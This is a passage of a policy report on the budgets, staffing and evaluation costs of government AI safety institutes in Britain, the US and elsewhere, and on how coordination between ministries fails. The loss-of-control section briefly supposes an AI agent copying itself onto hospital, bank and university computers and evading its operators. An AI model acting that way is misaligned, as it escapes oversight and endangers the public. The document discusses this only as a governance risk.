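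AISI's annual budget depends heavily on the missing dates. If the £120 million is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year. Over four years from April 2026, it would have £90 million a year. If ministers meant to spend it all in one year, AISI would have £180 million that year and £60 million the next, which would be a poor way to hire people. The three-year reading seems the most natural, because the money would then last until DSIT's existing research plans end, but the Treasury hasn't confirmed it.

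The £240 million plan plus the new £120 million comes to £360 million. The Indian Express gave the same total in May, but it can't have included the £120 million, which the chancellor announced five months later. The newspaper's figure probably consists of the £240 million, the £66 million for 2025-26, and £54 million for the unit's first two years.

The October package also included several sums for AI risk that don't go to AISI, among them £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

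### America's $10 million, and the larger figures around it

The American unit got $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (American budget documents use the unit's earlier name, CAISI.) Flat funding was a fairly mild outcome, because Congress cut NIST's laboratory research by $13.25 million for the same year, according to March 2026 slides by Gates and Szakal of the agency's budget and planning offices. That figure excludes earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular local projects.

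NIST itself puts the unit's existing base at $11 million. Inflation can't explain much of the difference between that and $10 million, because NIST added only about 1.7 per cent to its AI budget for rising costs, which would be $170,000 on $10 million. NIST may have rounded up, or it may count some work that it funds from its general AI budget.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the unit also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies improve their technology. Half of the loan plus the appropriation gave the unit about $15 million in 2026. The loan is a substantial sum for tests and computers, but it's a weak basis for permanent jobs because it runs out after two years.

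For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the unit's budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's submission. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, gives $28 million for the same request. The difference seems to come from inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, and about $0.9 million of that rise is an adjustment for higher costs across all AI work. The submission leaves this adjustment out of the unit's increase, while the slides apparently include all of it.

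NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations. The budget would otherwise shrink NIST's laboratories, and AI was the only research area for which the administration proposed an increase. Biotechnology, for example, would lose $20.4 million, more than the testing unit would gain. Some of NIST's biologists might be useful to a team that tests whether models can help someone make a pathogen, so the cut could undo part of the increase's benefit.

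Congress had not clearly accepted or rejected the request by November. The House of Representatives' draft spending bill gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million the administration wanted, but the June slides don't show how much of that would go to the unit. On 8 November, more than five weeks into fiscal 2027, the Associated Press still put the unit's funding at $10 million a year.

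The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to put the unit into law, with $20 million a year. He had offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported, but he withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he did so because he couldn't yet say exactly what the unit would need. Transformer's explanation is that a House rule stopped the committee from going above a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would only authorise the $20 million. If it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year, and could appropriate less.

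Some accounts use a larger figure of about $55 million, which is roughly what Congress provided for all of NIST's AI work in 2026 (NIST's own table has $56 million). That total covers the testing unit and NIST's research on measurement, benchmarks, guidelines and standards. The unit's $11 million base is about a fifth of it. Researchers elsewhere in the agency already use the other $45 million for other work, so it isn't necessarily available for testing frontier models.

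### The European Union, Japan, Canada and Singapore

Most other governments don't provide a figure directly comparable to AISI's. The European AI Office does much more than test models, so its full budget would be a poor measure of what the EU spends on analysis. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids worth €9.08 million for outside technical help with AI safety, such as tests for cyber attacks and loss of control. This narrower figure covers contractors for a limited period and excludes the salaries of the office's own safety unit.

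Japan's official budget, by contrast, may understate the cost of its institute, which relies mainly on secondees. If the organisations that lend them still pay some of their salaries, that part of the cost will appear in the accounts of a dozen ministries and companies rather than in the secretariat's budget.

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years to create an AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. A Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one, so the Canadian unit's planned funding is slightly smaller than that of its US counterpart.

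Singapore, the smallest country considered here, placed its institute in the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government had launched the centre in 2022 with S$50 million (about £29 million at the exchange rate The Straits Times used in October 2026). The institute's share is smaller, because the S$50 million funded the whole centre, which was already working on other subjects, such as how organisations can share data safely, before it became Singapore's AI safety institute.

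| Unit | Year | Amount | Status | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | From 2023 | £100m | Announced | Start-up money, not an annual budget |
| AISI | 2025-26 | £66m | Planned allocation | Research budget; AI Research Resource computing counted elsewhere |
| AISI | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60m a year | Planned allocation | As above; £240m over four years |
| AISI | Not stated | £120m | Announced October 2026 | Extra money for testing, research and standards |
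| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Enacted | Ceiling on the unit's appropriated money |
| CAISSI | Two years including 2026 | $10m | Loan | About $5m a year from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | $11m | NIST's baseline | Existing work before any increase |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | $27m or $28m | Requested | Baseline plus more testing and 34 posts |
| CAISSI | Each year, if passed | $20m | Proposed authorisation | Permission to appropriate, no money yet |
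| All NIST work on AI | Fiscal 2026 | $56m | Enacted | CAISSI and all other AI research and standards |
| European AI Office | 2025 tender | €9.08m | Offered to contractors | Outside technical help only |
| Canadian institute | Five years from 2024-25 | C$50m | Federal budget | Creation of the institute |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | From 2022 | S$50m | Announced | The whole host, including earlier work |

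### Whether the American unit has one-eighth of the British budget

The American unit's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to an Associated Press comparison carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reid's report converted £100 million to $134 million in October 2026. At that rate, AISI's £60 million for 2026-27 is worth $80.4 million, just over eight times the American figure.

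The claim is therefore right for the sums both governments had planned before October, but the fraction changes considerably with the budget figures used. AISI's website still listed £66 million a year in June 2026, which would make the fraction about one-ninth. Transformer says AISI has almost six times the American unit's funding, based on $15 million for the American unit, including the loan, and evidently on the older British figure.

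The October Budget widens the gap. If AISI gets £100 million a year, the American unit's $10 million would be about one-thirteenth of that. If Congress also approved the administration's full request, it would be one-fifth. Obernolte's $100 million would give the United States more than AISI's original £60 million but less than the possible £100 million.

The difference is more striking because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on a country's population. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, but it needs about the same amount of money to find out whether a particular model can break into a hospital's computers. Population therefore doesn't justify a smaller American testing budget, though the United States could reasonably rely on an ally's results if the two countries' units shared them fully.

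### How many people work in these units

AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff by the time DSIT (2026) published its last annual report in July, and AISI gave the same number on its website in June. The Indian Express reported in May that AISI had roughly 100 employees in all, most likely using the technical figure for the whole institute. AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total must be higher than 100. We can't say by how much, because its website doesn't give the number of policy staff or secondees.

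The American unit, CAISSI, is much smaller. Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that AISI had more than three times its staff. If Transformer counted only AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISSI has around 30 people. If it also counted AISI's policy and operations staff, CAISSI could be somewhat larger. NIST's budget submission gives a rough upper limit of 93, the number of permanent positions the agency had for all its AI work in 2026. Only some of those belong to the unit.

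An agency can have more positions than staff at work. In 2025 NIST had 81 AI positions but 67 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time employees as one, because some positions were vacant for part or all of the year. For 2026 it expected 82 full-time equivalents in 93 positions.

The American unit's 2027 request is mainly for technical staff, who would fill 29 of the 34 new posts. These include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two specialists in cyber offence and two physical scientists. The other five posts are for management and support. None of the new posts has "policy" in its title. This mix suits a unit that has to test models quickly, but its scientists will have to explain the results to the health department between tests or rely on officials elsewhere to do it.

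Agence Europe reported a staff of 140 at the European AI Office before the office's full powers took effect in August 2026. That figure covers the whole office, so although it seems larger than AISI's, the number of staff who could attack a frontier model's safeguards is certainly much lower than 140.

In Japan, a headcount alone would not show who employs the staff. Suppose the Japanese secretariat and a British team each have 20 engineers, but 15 of the Japanese engineers are secondees with two years left to serve. The two teams can do the same amount of work this year, but in two years the Japanese team will have to replace three-quarters of its members and teach the new ones how its tests work.

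### Pay, fixed terms and clearance

Both governments need people whom AI companies also want. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST's request budgets salaries of $143,913 for most of the new scientists and $169,279 for the senior ones, which are unlikely to tempt many people away from a company where they also own shares.

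NIST has more freedom over pay than an ordinary federal agency, because it can set a scientist's salary within its own broad pay bands. AISI goes further by adding a technical talent allowance to the normal civil service salary. Its job adverts in 2025 offered up to £145,000 a year, more than half of it from the allowance. At October's exchange rate that is about $194,000, well above NIST's budgeted figure for senior scientists, although other salaries are generally lower in Britain than in America. The allowance lets AISI pay an engineer more without raising the pay of every official at the same grade. It may also cause resentment when a tester earns more than the senior official who has to act on the test results.

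Besides high pay, AISI offers staff the chance to test unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company's employee can do. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads AISI's red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses), joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. AISI's chief scientist and research director previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The American unit has Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

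Kratsios proposed that experts should come into government for "tours of duty", which in practice means a few years. Short stays make the pay cut easier to accept and bring in people who have recently worked on the newest models. They also require constant recruitment: if everyone in a team of 30 stays for two years, the unit has to replace 15 people a year, and each newcomer needs time to become useful. NIST's request doesn't quite match Kratsios's idea, since all 34 posts are permanent, although people in those posts could still leave after a few years.

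An American agency can also borrow people from universities and certain non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years, extendable to four. The act doesn't cover employees of private companies, which avoids a conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models.

Security clearance takes more time out of a short appointment, because testers who need secret information have to wait while the government checks their backgrounds. If this takes six months, a tester on a two-year term spends a quarter of it waiting or working only on less sensitive tests. Citizenship can also be an obstacle. British vetting officers usually expect applicants to have lived in the country for several years, which is awkward for a unit that recruits abroad. A unit can give newcomers unclassified work while they wait, but this is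 easier for AISI, with its 100 technical staff, than for a team of 30.

NIST's plan assumes that the 34 new posts will be empty for about a quarter of the first year during hiring, so they will provide only 25 full-time equivalents. If hiring takes longer, NIST might have the money but too few testers.

The Associated Press reports that the American unit has also lost staff, and its head changed repeatedly in 2026. Each departure affects a small team more. NIST asked for just two specialists in cyber offence, so losing one to a company would halve the planned addition. The prospect of leaving can also affect the tests, because a tester who hopes to work for a particular company has a reason to be gentle with its model. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that temptation, but it would also make the government job less attractive.

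### Money per person

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so its £60 million comes to at most about £600,000 ($804,000) for each of them. The actual amount is lower because some of the money pays for grants and non-technical staff. Testers' salaries are far below £600,000.

If the American unit has 30 people, its $10 million comes to about $333,000 each, or $500,000 with the loan. These estimates are rough because Transformer gave only a ratio for the staff, but they suggest the American unit has less money per person as well as fewer people. Under NIST's request, pay and benefits for a new employee would average about $203,000 a year. If existing staff cost the same, about $130,000 of the $333,000 would remain for everything else, including computers, contractors, travel and running the models. AISI would have several times as much left per person, even after a generous allowance for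 policy staff and grants.

The administration's request would partly close this gap. The $16 million increase for 25 full-time equivalents is $642,000 per person, much closer to AISI's figure. Pay and benefits would take less than a third of it. NIST planned to spend $3 million on research contracts, $2.1 million on other outside services and $1.8 million on equipment. Most of the rest would go to communications, utilities and smaller purchases. Whoever drafted the request evidently thought that hiring more scientists without buying more equipment would be wasteful.

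NIST said the unit would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the funding increase and four without it. By 2029, it would publish 12 with the increase and five without. The extra $16 million in the first year works out to $4 million per additional report, but this is only a rough measure of cost because the unit also does tests that it doesn't publish. NIST set these targets before administration officials reportedly told the unit to stop publishing. If it does stop, it will miss even the lower target, regardless of funding.

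### What one evaluation costs

Running a frontier model can be expensive. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, had one model attempt its FrontierMath Erdős mathematics problems. The attempts cost over $220,000, which is 2.2 per cent of the American unit's $10 million and less than 0.3 per cent of AISI's £60 million.

The Epoch figure is for a mathematics test rather than a safety test, and many evaluations cost far less. A list of a thousand short questions may be cheap to run. The figure is closer to what a unit might pay to give a model a long, difficult task and let it try repeatedly. The American unit had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. At $220,000 each, 40 evaluations would cost $8.8 million, most of a year's appropriation, excluding staff pay for designing the tests and studying the results.

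A unit can save money by giving a model less time to think or fewer attempts at a test, but the results may then understate what the model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed in a day, and a criminal gang or a hostile state could pay for the extra time. If the government's testers can't, their report will make the model look safer than it is.

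Repeated attempts also give a more precise estimate of a model's success rate. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 per cent to 65 per cent. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from about 21 per cent to 40 per cent. The narrower range would be much more useful to a minister deciding whether hospitals should pay for new defences, but the tests would cost about ten times as much to run. AISI can probably afford that for its most important tests, while the American unit would have to choose more carefully which tests to repeat.

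Companies can reduce these costs by giving a government unit free or discounted use of their models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If AISI or CAISSI gets free access on similar terms, its published budget understates what it can do. But a company can withdraw credits more easily than Parliament can withdraw an appropriation, and it may be least generous when the unit wants to run a long test that could embarrass the company. OpenAI has nevertheless asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money. The request may be sincere, and OpenAI may also prefer a well-funded tester with no legal powers to a regulator.

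## How coordination between ministries fails

Even a well-funded unit cannot make hospitals safer just by discovering that a model can break into their computer systems. The health ministry still has to hear about the result, understand it and find money for repairs, and it may need help from the interior and finance ministries. Coordination fails when bodies that depend on one another in this way duplicate work, leave necessary work undone, withhold information or work against each other.

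### Nine degrees of coordination

The political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1965 definition of coordination is still standard. He called decisions coordinated if the people making them adjust them to avoid, reduce or outweigh the harm one does to another. Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, points out that problems also arise when programmes overlap or leave gaps, even if nobody is in conflict.

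Les Metcalfe, a professor of public management, divided coordination into nine levels, which he explains in an annex to his chapter of the OECD's *Regulatory Co-operation for an Interdependent World* (1994). He had the European Union in mind, but according to Peters the scale suits almost any government. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to an AI model that can attack hospitals.

| Level | What ministries do | Example |
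|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide independently | The health ministry plans its defences alone |
| 2 | Tell each other what they are doing | AISI sends the health ministry its test results |
| 3 | Consult each other before deciding | The health ministry asks AISI to comment on a draft plan |
| 4 | Avoid open disagreement | They check their public statements with each other |
| 5 | Look for agreement | They write a joint plan for tests and repairs |
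| 6 | Let a third party settle disputes | The cabinet decides who pays |
| 7 | Work within limits set by the centre | The finance ministry caps the cost of repairs |
| 8 | Follow common priorities | Ministers agree to protect hospitals before tax offices |
| 9 | Carry out one government strategy | Every ministry follows a single plan |

Metcalfe included the ninth level only for completeness, and few governments get near it. He noted that common priorities depend on the lower levels working. A cabinet committee can decide to protect hospitals first, but it will plan badly if nobody has told it which hospitals run the vulnerable software. The lower levels are easy to neglect because a prime minister can announce a new committee in an afternoon, while getting 15 ministries to exchange information reliably may take years.

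### Checking for harm

Much everyday coordination consists of making sure that nobody objects. In the 1970s Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf found that German ministries generally designed their proposals to avoid objections from other ministries, because the cabinet was unwilling to act while ministries disagreed. Scharpf called this negative coordination. *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr, 1994) contrasts it with positive coordination, in which ministries look together for the best overall solution.

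Negative coordination is common outside Germany too. Hustedt and Tiessen (2006), in *Central Government Coordination in Denmark, Germany and Sweden*, found that it was the dominant pattern in all three countries, although they relied mainly on existing studies. In Switzerland, ministries comment on each other's proposals through a formal procedure. It reveals conflicts with other policies but doesn't systematically look for ways in which the policies could help each other, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *How effectively do ministry officials/civil servants coordinate policy proposals?*

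Suppose a government wants its ministries to report serious AI incidents to a central unit. The defence ministry removes military systems from the proposal to protect secrets, the health ministry removes small hospitals to save them paperwork, and the finance ministry removes the budget. The final proposal harms none of the ministries, but the unit would collect very little information. No one was responsible for considering what the unit could learn by comparing an incident at a hospital with one at a bank.

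Scharpf and Mohr show how quickly the chance of agreement falls as more ministries can veto a proposal. If the ministries' interests are unrelated and each proposal is as likely to hurt a given ministry as to help it, a proposal that one ministry likes has a 1/2 chance of being accepted by a second ministry and a 1/4 chance of being accepted by two others. For *n* ministries the probability is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which for 15 ministries is 1 in 16,384. Real proposals are accepted much more often because officials don't write them at random, but officials often secure agreement by first removing anything that might annoy a colleague.

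### Links and handovers

A central unit can make exchanging information much simpler. If 15 ministries all deal directly with one another, they need 105 links (15 × 14 ÷ 2). If they all deal with a central unit instead, they need 15. A sixteenth ministry would add 15 links to the first arrangement and only one to the second.

This assumes that every pair of ministries has something to exchange, that every link takes the same effort, and that the unit passes on whatever the others need. The first assumption exaggerates the saving, since the culture and defence ministries may have little to tell each other about AI. The last is riskier, because all 15 ministries miss a result that the unit fails to share, whereas a breakdown between two ministries leaves the other 104 pairs unaffected. The unit also takes on most of the coordination work. One full-time liaison officer for each ministry would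 take up half of a 30-person team, and CAISSI has roughly 30 people.

AISI's results on Mythos Preview went through six steps, from access to a ministerial decision, with five handovers between them. If each handover independently succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a finding has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of getting all the way through. The people involved might not notice anything wrong, because each of them passes on four out of five of the findings they receive.

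The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because an election or a change of minister could block several handovers at once. If all five always succeed or fail together, the finding arrives 80 per cent of the time. If failures only tend to cluster, it arrives between 33 and 80 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare improvements. Raising the success rate of every handover to 90 per cent would get 59 per cent of findings through, while removing two of the five handovers would get 51 per cent through. Adding a second, independent route that is as unreliable as the first would raise the figure to 55 per cent. Publication can provide such a route, since an expert in the health ministry can read a public report without waiting for a briefing. Findings that get through can still be incomplete. For example, the British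 ministers' letter about Mythos omitted the caveat that AISI's tests had no active defenders.

### Duplicated tests and risks that nobody owns

Ministries duplicate tests when they don't know about each other's work, or when each wants its own capability. This wastes scarce experts' time and may annoy developers, who get several requests to test the same model. The best-documented British example concerns ordinary AI tools. According to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, 70 per cent of the government bodies that answered a survey were piloting or planning to use AI, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no systematic way to collect and share what they learned. The committee, whose MPs examine public spending, warned that this risked duplicating effort and cost, but didn't estimate how much money was wasted.

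Duplication can be useful. Peters notes that national security systems may deliberately use several sources of intelligence, to detect more threats and to catch false alarms. If two teams each miss a dangerous capability 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. The second team adds much less if it uses the same questions and equipment as the first, because it will tend to make the same mistakes. When American officials complained that the June 2026 order gave a new group work that CAISSI already did, the important question was whether the NSA's tests could catch something CAISSI's would miss.

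A risk that no ministry owns is usually one that doesn't fit clearly within any ministry's remit. Each ministry can reasonably assume that another is handling it, and any that volunteers has to pay for the work and take the blame if it goes wrong. The unit may then analyse the risk with no ministry to use the results, or never examine it because no ministry asks.

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show how coordination can fail even when many people are working on a problem. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes one team preparing for influenza and another working on rarer but more dangerous infections. Nobody adequately considered whether the second team's methods could help control a pandemic. Emma Reed, an official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

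Adding more bodies doesn't guarantee that any of them will cover the whole of a risk. The Welsh government had at least nine groups involved in preparedness, but its chief medical officer still had to set up another committee in 2018 because none of them looked at infectious diseases as a whole. Loss of control over AI could be missed in a similar way, because no ministry is obviously responsible for it. If an AI agent copied itself onto computers at hospitals, banks and universities, the health ministry, the finance ministry and the police would each have a reason to treat it as mostly someone else's problem.

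### Withheld information and conflicting advice

According to Peters, many organisations hoard information because it gives them power over others, even when sharing it would help them achieve their own goals. Negotiations make this worse, because a ministry that reveals how much it would gain from a joint project may have to pay more of the cost, so it has a reason to understate its interest. Scharpf and Mohr argue that this kind of bargaining is incompatible with a joint search for the best solution, which requires openness.

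Sometimes a ministry forgets to tell the others what it has decided, without any secrecy or hostility. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security decided that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico. Peters says it failed to tell the State Department, which then had to issue millions of extra passports. The same could happen if a cyber agency told every hospital to check its software with a frontier model, without asking the health ministry whether hospitals had anyone who could do it.

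Withheld information can also spoil the unit's tests. If the health ministry doesn't say which booking program its hospitals use, the testers may spend a month attacking the wrong one. The unit can also withhold information from ministries. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing, so an American department that doesn't usually work with it can no longer look up a new result for itself.

Ministries may also give conflicting advice even when they share information. Specialists tend to see a problem through their own training, so health officials and the police often disagree about how to deal with illegal drugs, and environment agencies may discourage intensive farming while the agriculture ministry encourages it. On frontier AI, a business department might urge small firms to adopt an agent while a cyber agency tells them to keep it away from their customers' data, and a firm that hears both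 will probably follow the advice that costs less to follow.

The two doubling times for AI capabilities are a small example. The British ministers' letter about Mythos gives four months, while AISI's estimate for cyber is 4.7 months. Over a year, the first implies an eightfold increase and the second slightly less than a sixfold one. Over two years, the increases would be 64-fold and about 34-fold. Someone planning how quickly hospitals need to replace old equipment would want to know which to use.

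Removing every disagreement before advice reaches ministers would be a mistake. At Metcalfe's fourth level, where officials try to speak with one voice, they may only be hiding their differences from outsiders. The two doubling times should have been reconciled, or at least explained, because they estimated much the same thing. But if AISI thinks a model could defeat a bank's defences and the cyber security agency doubts it, the finance minister should hear both views and the reasons for them.

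### Findings that no ministry acts on

A ministry may not act on even a clear warning if it would have to pay for measures that mostly benefit others. Its officials may also lack the authority to act, or may change jobs before they do. The unit's staff may then start writing for other researchers because nobody in government seems to use their work.

In Britain, for example, the government listed its 72 highest-risk old computer systems and prioritised them for repair in a plan running from 2022 to 2025. When the Committee of Public Accounts reported in March 2025, 21 of them still had no money for repairs. Another study of which systems were dangerous would not have helped much, because the government had already done that analysis. The committee was concerned that old systems would make it harder to use AI in public services, but they are also an obvious target for a model that can find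 software flaws.

Findings can also be forgotten when people leave. The Covid inquiry's first report concluded that turnover among ministers and civil servants had made the government forget past emergency exercises, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. AI units that hire people for a couple of years are particularly at risk. When a tester leaves in 2027, the unit loses their knowledge of which ministry received a warning in 2026 and what it promised to do.

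An unused finding is a coordination failure only if nobody decided whether to act on it. A health minister might read AISI's report, conclude that hospitals have more urgent problems, and spend the money on nurses. That could be a good decision.

### Evidence from official reviews

Hallett, a former judge, had legal powers to demand documents and sworn testimony. For the first report, her team disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the participants, obtained over 200 witness statements and called 68 witnesses. Few studies of government coordination have comparable access.

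Hallett mainly criticised the lead-department model, under which one department prepares for a particular risk on behalf of the whole government. The health department was responsible for pandemics. Hallett concluded that this model is fundamentally unsuited to emergencies that affect the whole of government, because the lead department can't settle the disputes that preparation creates. If the health department wanted health facilities at the border, it would need the Home Office to build them, and the trade and foreign ministries might have reasonable objections. If it wanted financial support for people who had to stay at home, the Treasury might reasonably worry about the cost. The health department had no authority over these other departments, and it also had its everyday work to do.

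Hallett therefore recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for such emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. Ministers refused, as Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* explains. They did strengthen the centre's role. In its response to the inquiry's second report, the UK Government says the Cabinet Office has worked with other departments on plans for pandemics and similar emergencies, which set out who does what and how to reach decisions. But the same response mentions new guidance for lead departments, so the model is still in use.

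The inquiry is very good evidence of what went wrong before Covid, but weaker evidence against lead departments in general. It set out to explain one disaster, so it had little reason to study smaller risks that other departments may have managed well. The Cabinet Office has also contributed to the confusion. A 2022 internal government review, which Hallett quotes, found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for new kinds of crisis, and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

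The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, examined divided responsibility for AI more directly in a March 2024 report, for which it surveyed government bodies. The Cabinet Office was then mainly responsible for getting the public sector to use AI, and DSIT for wider AI policy. The auditors were concerned that accountability was unclear and that the two departments' arrangements fitted together poorly. The Committee of Public Accounts took up the report, questioned both departments and received written evidence from academics, charities and technology companies.

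By then the government had moved the Cabinet Office's three digital teams into DSIT. The committee welcomed this, but was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. The reform had made it clearer who was responsible, but may have put a weaker department in charge. A year and a half after the new Government Digital Service opened in DSIT, Burnham divided AI adoption and the digital service between two departments again.

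Even clear central rules work only if departments follow them. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), published two months before DSIT's abolition, says that individual departments were responsible for their own AI strategies, security and checks. It also describes a mandatory standard for central government to publish details of the algorithms it uses in decisions. According to the Committee of Public Accounts, the website where these details are published held only 33 records in January 2025.

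### How far this applies to frontier AI

The pandemic evidence applies best to severe risks that would affect many ministries at once. A serious loss of control of an AI system would create similar disputes over costs and authority, and choosing a lead department would be even harder. The health department is the obvious lead on a virus, but no department is an equally obvious choice when an AI system evades its operators. If the lead-department model struggled with pandemics, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a loss of control.

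Many frontier AI risks are smaller than a pandemic. When a model finds a flaw in one company's software, the cyber security agency can warn users and help the company repair it without a cabinet committee. The lead-department model may work well enough for such cases. The evidence about pandemics is also of little use for understanding how to get information from developers, because a virus has no owner who can refuse access to it. And governments had centuries of experience with epidemics, while officials may still disagree about whether a particular AI risk is real.

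The evidence on AI adoption concerns the same technology as safety analysis but a different activity. Its lesson about leverage probably still applies and may understate the problem. Ministries often want AI tools that save them time, so if DSIT struggled to coordinate those, a unit asking for burdensome precautions can expect more resistance. The lesson about duplication applies less well. Ten ministries that each test the same minute-taking tool waste money, but a second independent test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could be very valuable.

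Neither body of evidence directly measures how often frontier AI findings get lost between ministries. To measure this, a government would have to follow a sample of its unit's findings for a year or two and record who received each one, when, and what they did in response. This would cost little compared with the tests.

### A lead ministry or a committee

When no ministry is responsible for a risk, the simplest remedy is to name a lead ministry, which gives the unit a contact and Parliament someone to question. This works best when the lead can do most of the job itself. The health ministry could lead on AI-assisted biological threats to patients, for example, but it would need other ministries' help with any plan involving borders or chemical suppliers, and without a way to resolve disputes it could only keep asking for that help.

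A committee can resolve disagreements between ministries if its members have enough authority. Hallett recommended one cabinet-level committee for major emergencies, chaired by the head of government or a deputy, with one group of senior officials beneath it. She wanted the officials to review all the other groups and cut their number, and the committee to complete this work within two years of her report. She found that British officials had concentrated too much on creating groups, sub-groups and documents, so adding a new committee while keeping all the old ones may make things worse.

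Coordination can also fail when a committee leaves out a minister it needs. In December 2022 the government announced a ministerial committee on resilience that included the defence secretary but not the health secretary, even though almost any major emergency will injure people or make them ill. Burnham's AI committee could have a similar gap if it includes only ministers already interested in AI.

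Scharpf and Mohr give a reason not to invite everyone to every discussion. They simulated several methods of coordination and compared the overall benefit with the effort of reaching agreement. A relatively small group that worked out a joint solution, and then had to get the consent of everyone outside it, achieved fairly large gains with moderate effort. It could also compensate outsiders who would lose. AISI, the health ministry and the cyber security agency could write the plan for a model that threatens hospitals, and the other ministries would then check it. The simulation used invented interests rather than those of real ministries, so it supports the general design more than any particular group size.

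### Joint staff and shared budgets

Joint staff mostly help when ministries withhold information from each other. An AISI tester who spends a year in the health ministry learns which systems hospitals depend on, and officials there get to know someone they can ask about a confusing result. The Committee of Public Accounts made a similar suggestion for digital policy, that the Cabinet Office consider placing a senior officer from the Government Digital Service in every department. Seniority is important because a junior secondee may understand the danger and still not get a meeting with the people who control the budget.

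Coordination between ministries depends heavily on individuals. Peters says that informal networks of career civil servants help governments coordinate, and that bringing in more outsiders has weakened these networks. AI units rely on outsiders for technical skills, so they will probably have fewer of these contacts. Overlapping appointments would help, since a departing liaison officer could introduce the next one and explain which warnings are still unresolved.

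A ministry may also refuse to pay for work that mainly benefits others. Suppose replacing a vulnerable program would cost the health ministry £20 million but save hospitals £10 million and other public services £30 million. The government as a whole would gain £20 million, but the health ministry would lose £10 million. It will probably refuse unless the other services contribute at least that much. A shared fund lets them contribute without negotiating each replacement from scratch.

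A shared fund makes it harder to say who is responsible for the money. Peters warns that strict financial accountability can discourage joint work, because auditors need to trace spending and parliaments need someone to blame. The fund therefore needs one named official who answers for it, even if several ministries decide how to use it. A shared fund also won't help much if the ministries disagree about whether the danger is real.

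### A duty to respond

A duty to respond would require a ministry to answer a serious finding by a fixed date. The ministry could accept the finding and say what it will do, reject it with reasons, or explain what further evidence it needs. Of the five remedies, only this one directly addresses sound analysis going unused. It wouldn't force a minister to follow the unit's advice, since an unelected body shouldn't have that power.

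Britain's response to the Covid inquiry's first report shows the value and limits of a duty to reply in writing. The UK Government promised to record and track its progress on the recommendations, and ministers' choice to keep lead departments is now on record. But the response's foreword said the government had set out actions to "address all" of the recommendations, according to Civil Service World. A ministry can "address" a recommendation while rejecting most of it, so the duty should require ministries to plainly accept or refuse each one.

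Poor compliance with the algorithm standard also suggests that a duty to reply may achieve little if nobody notices a missing answer. The unit could publish a list of overdue replies, or send it privately to a parliamentary committee when the subject is secret. The duty should cover only important findings. If AISI sent every ministry 50 findings a year, officials would soon reply only as a formality.

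The unit would also have to change how it writes. AISI's Trends Report deliberately avoids policy recommendations. AISI could keep to that and still tell the health ministry that a particular kind of hospital system is now vulnerable, estimate how certain the testers are, and ask which hospitals still use it. The ministry could respond to that more easily than to a graph of rising cyber capabilities.

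## What happens when the money is concentrated

If one body held most of the money for AI risk, a government would have fewer budgets to coordinate. But a ministry with no money of its own for AI risk would probably have few specialists, and might struggle to use the central unit's findings.

### Three meanings of concentration

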